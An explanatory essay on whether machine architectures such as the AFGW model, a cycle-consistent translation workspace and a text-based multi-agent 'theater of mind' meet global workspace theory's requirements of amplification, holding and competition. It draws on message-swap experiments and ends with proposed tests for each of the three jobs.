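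AFGW computes each token of its answer in four rounds, numbered 0 to 3. In every round, each of the two readers searches its own memory with a query, a list of numbers that depends on the question, the reader's private state and the latest broadcast. Every module then updates its private state and writes a packet of 640 numbers. A reader's packet contains the words it has just looked up and a summary of them.

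Next, the four packets compete with an empty option. Each of the five receives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one packet's score is 5 points above all the others, it gets about 97 per cent of the weight, and if it leads by 1 point, it gets about 40 per cent. The broadcast for the next round is the weighted mixture

b(r+1) = Σ π(e, r) · p(e, r)

where p(e, r) is the packet that module e writes in round r and π(e, r) is its weight. The empty option is a packet of zeros, so weight given to it makes the broadcast weaker. All four modules receive the same mixture.

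In round 0, the workspace is empty. The binding reader can already look up the football and find Jeff, but the location reader has no name to look up. Once a broadcast carries Jeff's name, the location reader can search for him, find "room" and answer. Two rounds would be enough for this exchange, but in the trained models the message that matters most is written in round 2 and guides the location reader's last search in round 3. Nothing reads the packets written in round 3, so He and Wu used them as a control.

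The part of the model that chooses the output word has no direct access to the workspace. It receives the question, the answer so far, and the private state and final search result of the answering module. A broadcast can therefore affect the answer only through the answering module. He and Wu trained AFGW only on the correct answers, first with questions that need one memory and then with a mixture that included questions needing both memories. They did not specify what the modules should send or when.

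### Swapping one message

He and Wu trained four main models, which answered 98 per cent of the two-memory questions about new worlds correctly. They then switched the workspace off by replacing everything the modules received from it with zeros. Accuracy on these questions fell by 69 to 78 percentage points, while accuracy on one-memory questions fell by at most 2.3.

Without the workspace, the models got 21 to 27 per cent of the answers right, while a good guesser that saw only the question and the answering module's own memory could get 46 to 53 per cent. He and Wu conclude that the models learned to depend on the workspace more than the design requires. However, the workspace was on whenever the models trained on two-memory questions, so they were not trained to guess the answers without it.

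The drop shows that the workspace carries something the answer needs, but this could work in two ways. The binding reader could send Jeff's name for the location reader to look up in its own memory, which He and Wu call recombination. Alternatively, the binding reader could work out the whole answer and the location reader could just relay it.

He and Wu swap a message between two texts to test how the location reader uses the binding reader's packet. In the first text, Jeff has the football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They run the model on the second text and record the binding reader's packet from round 2. Then they run the model on the first text with this packet in place of the original and let everything else proceed as usual. If the location reader doesn't use the packet, the answer is still "room". If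 it passes on an answer already in the packet, the answer is "kitchen". If it takes Bill's name from the packet and searches its own memory, the answer is "hospital", which is wrong for both texts.

An ordinary swap would use a second text that differs only in who holds the football. Bill would then be in the hospital in both texts, so relaying and recombining would give the same answer. The test can distinguish them because its second text also changes where Bill is. He and Wu first tried the test on small networks they had built either to relay or to recombine, and it was correct in all 4,096 cases.

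After the swap, the four main models gave the recombined answer in 97.2 per cent of 2,048 cases, the relayed answer in 1.0 per cent and the original answer in 0.7 per cent. Without a swap, they gave the recombined answer in 0.4 per cent of cases. In worlds with eight objects, people and places, the same models gave the recombined answer after the swap in 95 per cent of cases, without further training.

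He and Wu then traced how the broadcast packet acts. After the swap, the location reader's last search moves from Jeff's sentence to Bill's, whose weight rises from about 0.01 to between 0.52 and 0.63. When they left the swapped packet in place but restored the original query for the last search, the original output came back in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they kept the original packet and inserted only the changed query, they reproduced the effect of the swap, again in 2,047 cases. A packet naming a third person, Cara, produced a query that found Cara's place in 572 of 586 cases. The packet therefore works as a search key for the location reader's own memory.

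### Training decides how the workspace is used

The same architecture can learn to relay. He and Wu trained two versions in which the sender could read both memories. For one version, they randomly altered the answering module's records in every two-memory training example, so only the sender could work out the answer. When tested with intact records, both versions correctly answered at least 511 of 512 questions, and both failed without the workspace. An ordinary swap changed the answer in the same way in both. In the three-way test, however, the version trained on altered records relayed 511 of 512 answers, while the other recombined all 512. Altering the records in only a quarter of the examples was enough to make four further models relay most or all of the time.

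He and Wu also built a workspace model in which a single module reads every sentence and the output stage can read the workspace directly. The model has several modules, competition and a broadcast to all of them, and it answered every question correctly. But when the researchers replaced the broadcast to the modules with zeros or with a broadcast from another input, none of 2,048 outputs changed. The module that reads the sentences does both searches itself and carries the intermediate name in its private state. Including a broadcast in a model's design is therefore no evidence that the trained model uses it.

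Removing a workspace can also understate its role. In another variant, the two readers had a second connection, and He and Wu switched the workspace off in half of the training examples. After training, the two models of this kind lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers when the workspace was zeroed. But swapping one packet changed 76 and 134 answers to the recombined one, while random noise of the same size changed 3 and 2. The models had learned to work without the workspace but still used its contents when available. This is less of a problem for the feedback removals in the brain simulations, because those networks were not trained to compensate.

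The swap also works in an ordinary transformer if researchers know where the message is. He and Wu had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct name the owner of an object and then look up that person's locker code in a table. Replacing the internal representation of the name raised recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The effect depended on which table rows the model attended to. He and Wu suggest next testing workspace-like representations in large models, such as the J-space, but researchers must first identify which later parts of the model read them.

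### Is anything amplified?

The workspace in AFGW does not amplify packets, because no weight can exceed 1 and a packet enters the broadcast at full size at most. The modules that receive a packet can scale it up, and a small message can have a large effect on a search, but neither effect requires a loop. AFGW has a loop in principle, because the binding reader also receives the broadcast and uses it in its next search, which could make its next packet stronger. He and Wu did not measure whether this happens.

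One of their experiments comes close to testing for ignition. In four earlier models, trained on fewer worlds, they varied the weight of the swapped packet. The swap had 1 to 3 per cent of its full effect at a weight of 0.01, 46 to 60 per cent at 0.3, and all of it at 0.97. The effect at 0.3 is more than proportional to the weight, so the effect levels off as the weight grows.

Three weights are too few to tell a gradual rise from a threshold near 0.3, and the averages don't show what happens in single cases, where the model must name one place or another. A better test would measure, at many weights, how much of the location reader's final search falls on Bill's sentence and how much on Jeff's. An abrupt switch in each case would indicate a threshold, but the search itself could produce one without reverberation. He and Wu list ignition among the properties they have not yet tested.

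### How long does anything last?

A broadcast in AFGW lasts one round. The formula has no term that carries the old broadcast forward, so a message persists only if some module sends it again. Private states last longer because each module's new state depends on its previous one. But after each token, the model resets all private states and the workspace to zero and starts the four rounds again.

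Only text carries over from one token to the next: the question, the sentences in memory and the answer so far. He and Wu prove that if a change made during the first token leaves that token the same, the rest of the answer stays the same, so the swapped packet can influence later tokens only through the first. Some names in these worlds take several tokens, and the models still completed the recombined answer nearly every time, so the beginning of a name must usually be enough for them to finish it. Like an ordinary language model, AFGW holds information by being able to look it up again.

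One variant, with a single sender and three answering modules, keeps the results longer. The modules hold information about people's places, colours and access rights. The model runs the four rounds once per input. Each answering module then stores its result and writes its whole answer from it. Swapping one packet made all three modules give their own recombined answers in 84 per cent of 1,024 cases, compared with 3 per cent without the swap. This is AFGW's strongest evidence for broadcast, because three modules used the same message in different ways. The results last because the model stores them, so no activity needs to circulate.

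He and Wu also tested a workspace divided into four slots, a design that Anirudh Goyal and colleagues introduced in 2022. Swapping one packet produced the recombined answer in 235 and 213 of 512 cases in the two models, and swapping three successive packets did so in 432 and 416. The slots probably keep part of the earlier messages, so some old content remains after one packet is replaced. That would be a form of holding information across rounds, though still within a single token.

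### Does competition matter?

At first sight, competition in AFGW is strong. In the four earlier models, the sender's packet received between 96 and 99.5 per cent of the weight in round 2, which left almost nothing for the other packets and the empty option. To find out whether this matters, He and Wu trained matched versions of the main models in which all five options always had a weight of one fifth. The figures are numbers of cases out of 2,048:

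| | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to two-memory questions | 2,006 | 2,001 |
| Correct answers with the workspace off | 488 | 495 |
| Recombined answers after swapping one packet | 1,990 | 1,835 |
| Recombined answers after swapping three packets | 2,001 | 2,001 |

Removing the competition barely affected accuracy or the way the models combined information. The learned weights only concentrate the message in one packet. With equal weights, the message spreads over several rounds, so swapping a single packet changes fewer answers.

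Much of this is due to the task. For each question, only one module has anything the answering module needs, so the answering module can ignore the other packets, and little is gained when they enter the workspace. The learned weights also hardly varied from one world to another. The competition selects a module according to the type of question, whereas in the attentional blink, T1 and T2 could each enter the workspace. A more demanding test would use two binding readers with different records of who holds the football. With equal weights, the workspace would then broadcast a blend of the two names, and the model might need competition to choose one.

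Even with such a conflict, AFGW could not reproduce the blink. Its softmax reduces the share of the losing packets but doesn't silence the modules that wrote them, and the model computes new weights in every round. The previous broadcast can influence these weights, so a winner might gain an advantage in the next round, but that advantage would end when the model finishes the current token, if not sooner.

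### A shared space for translation

AFGW's modules use a common format because He and Wu trained them together. In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen and Kanai (2020) proposed a way to connect existing networks, such as those for images, language and movement. Each network summarises its input as a list of numbers in its own latent space. The workspace is a further latent space, trained to translate between the others. The main training rule, cycle-consistency, requires that translating something from one network's format to another's and back returns the original. The method therefore needs few or no matched examples, such as pictures paired with descriptions.

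The workspace sends out a query based on the current task and connects the networks whose keys match it. A very striking input has a "master key" that gains access whatever the task. Each connected network copies its content into the workspace, which translates it for all the others. After the vision network recognises a tiger, the workspace contains the word "tiger" and a plan to flee, but the system speaks or runs only if the corresponding network is connected. Several networks can be connected at once, but they compete because the workspace is much smaller than all the other latent spaces combined.

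This design has a real loop, because each translation feeds back into the shared space. VanRullen and Kanai describe the content as "reverberating ad infinitum", which they suggest might be what ignition means. If every round trip returned exactly the same content, the loop would behave like the one-unit circuit with w = 1, which holds its activity without fading. If each trip preserved 95 per cent of the signal, 8 per cent would remain after 50 trips. Cycle-consistency trains the loop to preserve content, which helps it hold a signal more than amplify one. The training rule does not give the loop a threshold, and the proposal includes nothing like spike-rate adaptation to end the circulation.

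The 2020 paper proposes a design and reports no experiments. Other groups have since built versions of it. According to He and Wu, these versions can learn from few matched examples and apply a behaviour learned on one kind of input to another without retraining. He and Wu add that researchers have evaluated trained workspaces by measuring performance and by removing the workspace, and that neither method shows what the workspace does with its content.

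*An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture* (2026) uses learned weights to combine the workspace's inputs, which the earlier method mixed at random during training. Frozen networks encode each kind of input, and trained encoders convert the results to the workspace format. The system averages the converted inputs with equal weights and turns the average into a query. It then compares this query with a key for each input, and a softmax gives the weights for the final mixture, which decoders translate back into each network's own format. The learned weights should let the workspace rely less on an unreliable input, though an input that badly distorts the average also distorts the query used to weight it. These steps involve selection but no reverberation, because the final mixture does not feed back into the weights.

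### A workspace made of text

In Shang's (2026) *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, the workspace is text that several language models read and add to. In each cycle, an attention agent retrieves relevant memories from a database, a generator agent proposes several thoughts, and a critic agent scores each from −5 to +5. A meta agent picks one, not necessarily the highest-scoring, and decides whether to reply to the user or think for another cycle. The system adds only the chosen thought to its short-term memory, and in later cycles every agent receives that memory except the one that writes the reply.

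The competition is strict, since only one thought enters the workspace per cycle and the others are dropped. However, all the candidates come from the same generator, so specialised processors do not compete with one another. Shang describes agents that respond to a broadcast when it falls within their expertise, but the published algorithm calls them in a fixed order. Earlier winners also stay in short-term memory, so the workspace contains many thoughts at once.

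Content lasts much longer than in AFGW. The system keeps the chosen thoughts word for word until the short-term memory exceeds a set length. It then stores the useful lessons in the database and replaces the rest with a summary. Thoughts stay available without having to circulate. A new thought can build on an old one, but no rule strengthens a thought for having already been selected.

The design does contain a mechanism that works against persistence. If the system's thoughts become repetitive, the generator's temperature rises, which makes its output more random. The rule is

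T = T_base + α · exp(−βH)

where H is an entropy meant to measure how varied the recent thoughts are, and α and β set the strength of the effect. The purpose resembles that of spike-rate adaptation in the brain simulations.

The formula for H may not measure repetition, though. It measures how evenly the latest thought's similarity is spread over several clusters of earlier thoughts. If a system alternated between two very different topics, each thought would clearly fit one cluster, so H would be low and the temperature would rise even though the system was not stuck.

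Shang provides the prompts and code but reports no experiments, so it is unknown whether the agents use what the workspace broadcasts. The swap used by He and Wu would be easy to apply here because the message is ordinary text. Replacing a chosen thought with one from another run would show whether, in the next cycle, the agents ignore the replacement, repeat it, or combine it with what they retrieve from their own memory.

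## Which of the three jobs a machine workspace must do

Neither AFGW nor Shang's system has a rule that makes a message sustain itself. Whether either system has a workspace depends on which of the three jobs are essential to a workspace and which only reflect how neurons implement one.

Three tests help to separate these jobs. The removal test is whether one content can still affect many processors without the job. The substitution test is whether something other than a loop can do the job. The contrast test is whether the job is part of the theory's explanation of why people are conscious of some things and not others.

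A machine workspace must do any job that broadcast requires. If broadcast works without a job but the contrast depends on it, a machine that doesn't do that job can share information but lacks a workspace in the theory's sense. The substitution test shows only whether the machine needs a loop.

### What the 1998 model needed

The Stroop model shows how much biology the theory's authors thought they could leave out. Dehaene and colleagues built it from units that each stood for about 100 neurons and had an activity between 0 and 1. It has no spikes, no conduction delays and no separate currents for different receptors. Changeux and Dehaene later discussed "minimal models" of effortful tasks separately from their detailed physiological simulations. The activity of an excitatory unit is

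activity = sigmoid(A × F(D))

where A is the ordinary input, D is the descending input from higher units, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. F is the suppressing or amplifying factor between 0 and 2, and it equals 1 when there is no descending signal. Suppose the ink supplies an input of 2 and the word an input of 3. Left alone, the ink unit reaches 0.88 and the word unit 0.95. If the workspace sets F to 1.8 for the ink and 0.3 for the word, the ink unit reaches 0.97 and the word unit drops to 0.71, so the weaker input wins.

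Two rules change the workspace after each response. The first concerns vigilance, V, which acts as a descending signal to every workspace unit and so affects how easily the units become active:

after a correct response, V falls by 0.1 V

after an error, V rises by 0.5 (1 − V)

Three errors in a row raise V from 0.1 to 0.89, and V falls back below 0.1 only after 21 correct responses in a row. The reward rule halves a short-term multiplier on the connections between active units after an error. In every other case, the multiplier recovers a fifth of the remaining distance to 1, so a connection weakened by one error is back to 74 per cent of its strength after three correct responses. An error therefore makes the whole workspace more excitable and weakens the connections within the pattern that produced the error.

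Once the network had learned to name the ink, any lapse in workspace activity led immediately to an error, and each error set off intense workspace activity again. With practice, the direct connections from ink to name grew stronger, and eventually the network answered correctly without workspace activity.

The result most relevant to machines is that the network can name a plain colour without the workspace if it responds immediately, but needs the workspace if it must respond after the colour has gone. Mutual excitation between workspace and processor units keeps the colour active during the delay. Only the delay changed, so the workspace was needed to hold the colour. The paper mentions this briefly and gives no figures for how long the network could wait.

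The Stroop model is good evidence that Dehaene and colleagues did not think a workspace needed spikes, slow receptors or oscillations. It is weaker evidence that loops are optional, because excitatory connections among the workspace units hold the pattern between trials. Dehaene and colleagues also limited the model to effortful tasks and did not present it as a full description of a conscious workspace. *Apophatic science*, a critical essay on computer models of consciousness, nevertheless attributes to Dehaene the view that this network is conscious. The essay relies on a later definition of which representation in a brain counts as conscious, but the paper containing that definition also treats self-monitoring as a separate part of consciousness. The Stroop network gets its error signal from outside and does not monitor itself.

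### What researchers require of a machine

The later paper, *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017), defines the relevant property, global availability, in computational terms. A system has it when it selects a piece of information, holds it over time and shares it among its modules. The paper's example is a thirsty elephant that walks up to 50 kilometres to a water hole. The elephant has to pool what it sees and remembers, choose one destination, stick to that choice and coordinate everything else towards it. A bacterium may get by with an uncoordinated contest between its sensorimotor systems, but such a contest fails when an animal has to bridge a delay or resist a short-term urge. This explanation of what a workspace is for includes holding and competition but not amplification.

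Olivia Carter, Ned Block, Victor Lamme and others objected in a letter that neither global availability nor self-monitoring is necessary or sufficient for subjective experience. They added that some machines would already be conscious if these abilities were strong signs of consciousness. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider replied that the first claim assumes what is in dispute. They cited blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can locate objects that they report not seeing. These patients lose global availability, self-monitoring and experience together. This pattern fits their view, but it would also occur if all three depended on some further property of the brain.

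Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, compare several lists of conditions for a workspace. The most influential list, which Butlin, Long and colleagues proposed in 2023, has four conditions: specialised modules that can work in parallel, a workspace of limited capacity with selective attention, broadcast of the workspace's contents to all modules, and state-dependent attention. With state-dependent attention, the current state of the system influences what enters the workspace next, so the system can consult one module after another.

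Butlin, Long and colleagues list recurrence under a different theory, associated with Lamme, which ties conscious vision to loops within sensory areas. Their workspace conditions still imply some recurrence, because broadcast has to send information back to the modules that take in the input. But these conditions require only that the result of one step affect a later step, not that any representation sustain itself. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), they use such indicators to help judge how confident to be that a particular system is conscious.

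Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini derive four conditions by asking what consciousness is useful for and imagining a conscious system with one feature removed. They require parallel modules whose representations compete to pass through a bottleneck, a competition that both the modules and the workspace influence. The workspace must maintain and manipulate the representations, in part to make them more coherent, and broadcast them to enough modules. They see no reason coherent action would require the nonlinear ignition found in neurons.

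Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these conditions to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. Park and colleagues' agents, which live in a simulated town called Smallville, store observations, beliefs and plans in one long text file and retrieve entries by importance, recency and relevance. Everything enters the file, so nothing competes for entry, and it is not clear that the agents have separate modules. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore doubt that these agents are conscious. They propose splitting the file into modules for perception, beliefs, and desires and plans, which would compete for a central workspace. They argue that if global workspace theory is correct, such an agent would be conscious, and that programmers could easily build one.

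*Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) questions whether a machine needs a limited workspace. It argues that human brains need a selective clearing-house to avoid overload, but that a high-capacity AI system might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems without one.

Others require much more of a machine. Some functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, think that a conscious machine must also match the brain at a lower level, which might include ignition. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, biological naturalists hold that consciousness requires a living substrate. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* takes the biological view seriously and doubts that we can judge whether a particular AI system is conscious.

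| Position | Amplification | Holding | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehaene, Lau and Kouider | Not in the definition | Required | Required |
| Butlin, Long and colleagues | Not listed | Not listed separately | Required, with limited capacity |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Not listed | Required | Required, but the workspace can be any size |
| Ignition is essential | Required, and all or none | Required | Required |

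Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss two objections that apply to the three tests. The first is that tiny systems can meet functional conditions. They describe a network of about five neurons that comes close to meeting their own conditions. Similarly, a pair of bistable units with a few receivers attached would come close to doing all three jobs. The second objection is that the theory rests on comparisons between conscious and unconscious processing in the same person. Such comparisons cannot reveal a requirement that both cases meet, such as living tissue.

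They reply that a critic should name the missing condition, give a scientific reason for it and show that machines lack it. This is a fair demand, but the second objection still limits the contrast test, which can show that the theory depends on a job but not that the job is enough for experience.

### Amplification

A machine workspace must make a message affect its receivers, but it does not have to amplify the message. In the 2005 simulation, weak signals needed feedback because neurons have firing thresholds and the response to a brief stimulus soon dies away. A machine can deliver a message at full strength, as AFGW does when one packet gets nearly all the weight. A weak message can also be enough, since floating-point numbers have about the same relative precision at 0.01 as at 1 and the receiver can scale them up.

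A single connection of strength 5 can therefore replace the loop, since it gives the same gain as the self-exciting unit with w = 0.8 without the slow build-up. But a loop can average out noise, which a single weight cannot. When a steady input carries rapidly fluctuating noise, the unit with w = 0.8 has a signal-to-noise ratio about 2.2 times that of a unit without a loop. This improvement comes from the unit's longer memory, not its larger response, so it counts as part of the holding job.

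The contrast test is less clear-cut. Huang and Wang summarise the theory as saying that a representation must be amplified and sustained through interactions with workspace neurons before many processes can use it. But Dehaene, Lau and Kouider cite an experiment in which attention amplified the processing of an object without making people conscious of it. They also note that the brain accumulates evidence from stimuli that people never see. Amplification can therefore help a representation reach the workspace, but does not guarantee that it will.

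A machine workspace has to give its contents enough effect on the receivers, but it does not also need a loop to amplify them. Defenders of ignition can reply that the theory requires a sudden jump as well as a large response. A machine can provide the features of that jump separately. To act, an organism has to settle on one interpretation of the evidence, and a machine can do that in one step by taking the highest score. Keeping the result afterwards is holding. The remaining feature is abruptness, and Rahbar found steep transitions in models that have no loop within a pass. Anyone who insists on neuron-like ignition needs to explain what it adds to a single lasting choice.

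### Holding

A broadcast that disappears before any processor can read it is useless, so holding passes the removal test. How long the broadcast must last depends on the task. One round is enough for AFGW, but a chain of operations needs more. To work out 3 × 4 + 2, a system has to hold the 2 while it multiplies, then hold the 12 until it adds. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider cite evidence that people can pass information through such a series of operations only when they are conscious of it.

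For machines, the relevant measure of how long a content lasts is therefore the number of successive operations that can use it after its source has gone, not the time in milliseconds. In the 2005 simulation, a signal takes about 25 milliseconds to travel round the loop inside a column, so an ignition of 200 to 300 milliseconds lasts about 8 to 12 trips. A computer could run the same number of steps in microseconds, with the same number of chances to use the content.

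Holding information does not require a loop. Language models use stored context, and the brain may use strengthened synapses. Even the Stroop model keeps some information without activity, because its connection multipliers carry the effect of an error over several trials.

The theory uses holding to distinguish conscious from unconscious processing. Dehaene and Naccache listed durable maintenance of information among the abilities that require consciousness. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider describe the effects of unconscious stimuli as mostly small, variable and short-lived, though they note that these effects fade more slowly than researchers first expected. But a second target can be held outside the workspace, and silent traces can outlast a stimulus that nobody saw. The theory therefore also requires that the content stay usable by many processors through several operations.

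Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote a review by Mashour and colleagues that distinguishes silent memory states, which only store earlier results, from attended items, which can drive further operations such as rotating a mental image. By this standard, unread text in a database is stored but not held in the workspace. It enters the workspace when attention reads it and later operations depend on it.

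A language model's context is a harder case, because attention can reach any part of it at each token. The 1998 postulate that a workspace representation may stay active despite changes in sensory input suggests asking whether content persists without its source. Content that the model has to reread from the user's sentence each time depends on that sentence. A thought that the model has written down remains even if someone deletes the sentence that prompted it. But while the model isn't attending to that thought, the thought is stored and not active.

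Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a related objection, that a workspace must actively maintain its contents. They answer with a refresh function, which rescores the existing contents each time new items compete for entry and discards those that fall below a threshold, such as the median score of the newcomers. Suppose an item scores 0.8 for importance and relevance, plus a recency score that starts at 1 and halves each cycle. Its total falls from 1.8 to 1.3, 1.05 and 0.93, so it leaves after three cycles if the threshold is 1. An item that scores 1.2 for importance and relevance alone would stay until the threshold rose or its relevance fell. The fading recency score plays roughly the same role as spike-rate adaptation in the 2005 simulation.

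According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Baars held the stricter view that a content stays in the workspace only if the processors that receive it send positive feedback. A programmer could add this by raising an item's score whenever a module uses it. Recent use would then help to keep the item in the workspace. This is a kind of loop, but it passes through a score rather than through the activity that represents the content.

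### Competition

A workspace can still broadcast without competition, since AFGW works almost as well with equal weights. But AFGW's packets never conflict, and when two contents do conflict, broadcasting a mixture of them can cause trouble.

Suppose a broadcast is 60 per cent "Jeff" and 40 per cent "Bill". Each receiver scores each person's record at ten times that person's share of the mixture, then turns the scores into weights with a softmax. A receiver with no other preference puts 88 per cent of its weight on Jeff's record. A receiver that gives Bill's record an extra 3 points puts only 27 per cent on Jeff's. The two receivers act mainly on different people, so the system has not broadcast one content. If the mixture were 97 to 3, both would put more than 99 per cent on Jeff's record.

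The shares in a graded mixture add up to 1, so one content's gain is another's loss, and in that sense every softmax involves competition. But the theory requires a stronger result. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider describe unconscious processing as working with many possibilities at once, of which only one sample becomes conscious at a time. This suggests that a mixture can meet the theory's requirement if all the receivers settle on the same content, even if traces of another remain, but not if different receivers settle on different contents.

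A single pass can produce a clear winner. A softmax divides the scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into weights. With scores of 2 and 1, the winner gets 73 per cent of the weight at a temperature of 1 and more than 99.99 per cent at a temperature of 0.1. Selecting only the highest score gives the winner all the weight.

In the brain simulations, an established content can exclude a stronger newcomer. A single pass can't do this because it has no memory of the previous winner. Suppose the current content scores 1.0 and a new one scores 1.4. A softmax with a temperature of 0.1 gives the newcomer 98 per cent of the weight. If the system adds 1 point to the score of whatever is already in the workspace, the current content keeps more than 99 per cent. The machine therefore has to remember which content won the previous step. This is recurrence in the broad sense, but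 it doesn't require any content to excite itself.

Competition is central to the contrast test. In the theory, it explains the attentional blink, inattentional blindness and binocular rivalry, in which people shown a different picture in each eye see the two alternately. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider define the conscious representation as the one that wins the competition. But competition alone is not enough, because processors compete too. When the Stroop network reads a word printed in a conflicting colour, inhibition between the naming units suppresses the response to the ink while the workspace does nothing. The workspace adds a choice that many processors share and that the workspace's own state can change.

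Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept competition as a requirement but not a limit on the size of the workspace. They imagine someone whose working memory expands from seven items to ten thousand, and argue that this person would be conscious of much more, not unconscious. The example shows that the particular number does not matter, but not that a workspace can do without limits, because such a person would still leave most of what their processors compute out of the workspace.

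It may also aim at the wrong limit, since working memory can hold several items, whereas the theory's strict limit is on how many can be consciously accessed at one moment. Their conditions are also in tension, because representations have nothing to compete for if the workspace can take them all. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can avoid this by limiting how much enters at a time, as their competition function does when it selects 50 items.

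*Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* raises a stronger challenge, because a machine with enough capacity might make all its information available to every subsystem. Such a machine could coordinate its behaviour as long as its contents did not conflict, but it would lack the contrast between selected and unselected information that global workspace theory is meant to explain. It might be conscious for some other reason, but the theory would give no grounds for saying so.

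### An experiment for each job

AFGW's variant with one sender and three answering modules is a good place to start because researchers know every path information can take. To test amplification, they could blend the name in the sender's record with a blank, in 20 steps from fully blank to fully intact. At each step, they would check whether a probe can read the name from the sender's packet and whether the three receivers use it. They would then repeat each run with the packet multiplied by a constant before the broadcast.

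Even with an intact record, the machine fails if the receivers use the name only after the experimenter has strengthened the packet, because the machine cannot give the information enough effect on its own. Ignoring faint names is not a failure, since people miss faint stimuli too. In a machine with a loop, researchers could also replace the loop with a fixed multiplier that supplies the same gain. If no multiplier restores the answers, the loop was doing more than amplifying.

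Researchers could test holding in an ordinary language model. They could give it the sentence "The parcel weighs 47 kilograms", followed by 10, 100 or 1,000 tokens of unrelated text. They would then delete the sentence and the numbers the model had computed for the sentence's tokens, and ask a question that takes two steps, such as what half the weight plus ten would be. Varying the question would make it hard for the model to prepare the answer in advance.

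The model fails if it does no better than chance after the shortest delay, because it could then use the content only by rereading the source. If it passes, the longest delay after which it still beats chance measures how long it stores the weight. A second version would leave the sentence in place and change the model's internal value from 47 to 63 at a single token. The model is carrying the content forward if later steps use 63, and rereading the sentence if they return to 47. AFGW, which starts afresh at each token, would fail any version that deletes the record between two tokens of its answer.

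To test competition, researchers could add a second sender with conflicting records to the same AFGW variant and have the three receivers answer questions about whoever holds the football. They would make the two messages about equally strong, vary which is slightly stronger, and count how often all three answers concern the same person. The answers would always concern the same person if a single message won, whereas they would do so on a quarter of trials if each receiver chose between the messages independently with even odds.

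Agreement near a quarter is a failure. So is perfect agreement if the same sender wins every time, because that would be fixed wiring.

He and Wu's method of choosing worlds in which each explanation predicts a different answer would also work for testing timing. Jeff's name would enter the workspace first, and the machine would begin a two-step question, such as who else is in the same place as the holder of the football. Bill's name would arrive between the steps. The machine fails if it finds Jeff's place and then looks for Bill's companions, because it has let the second content in before finishing with the first.
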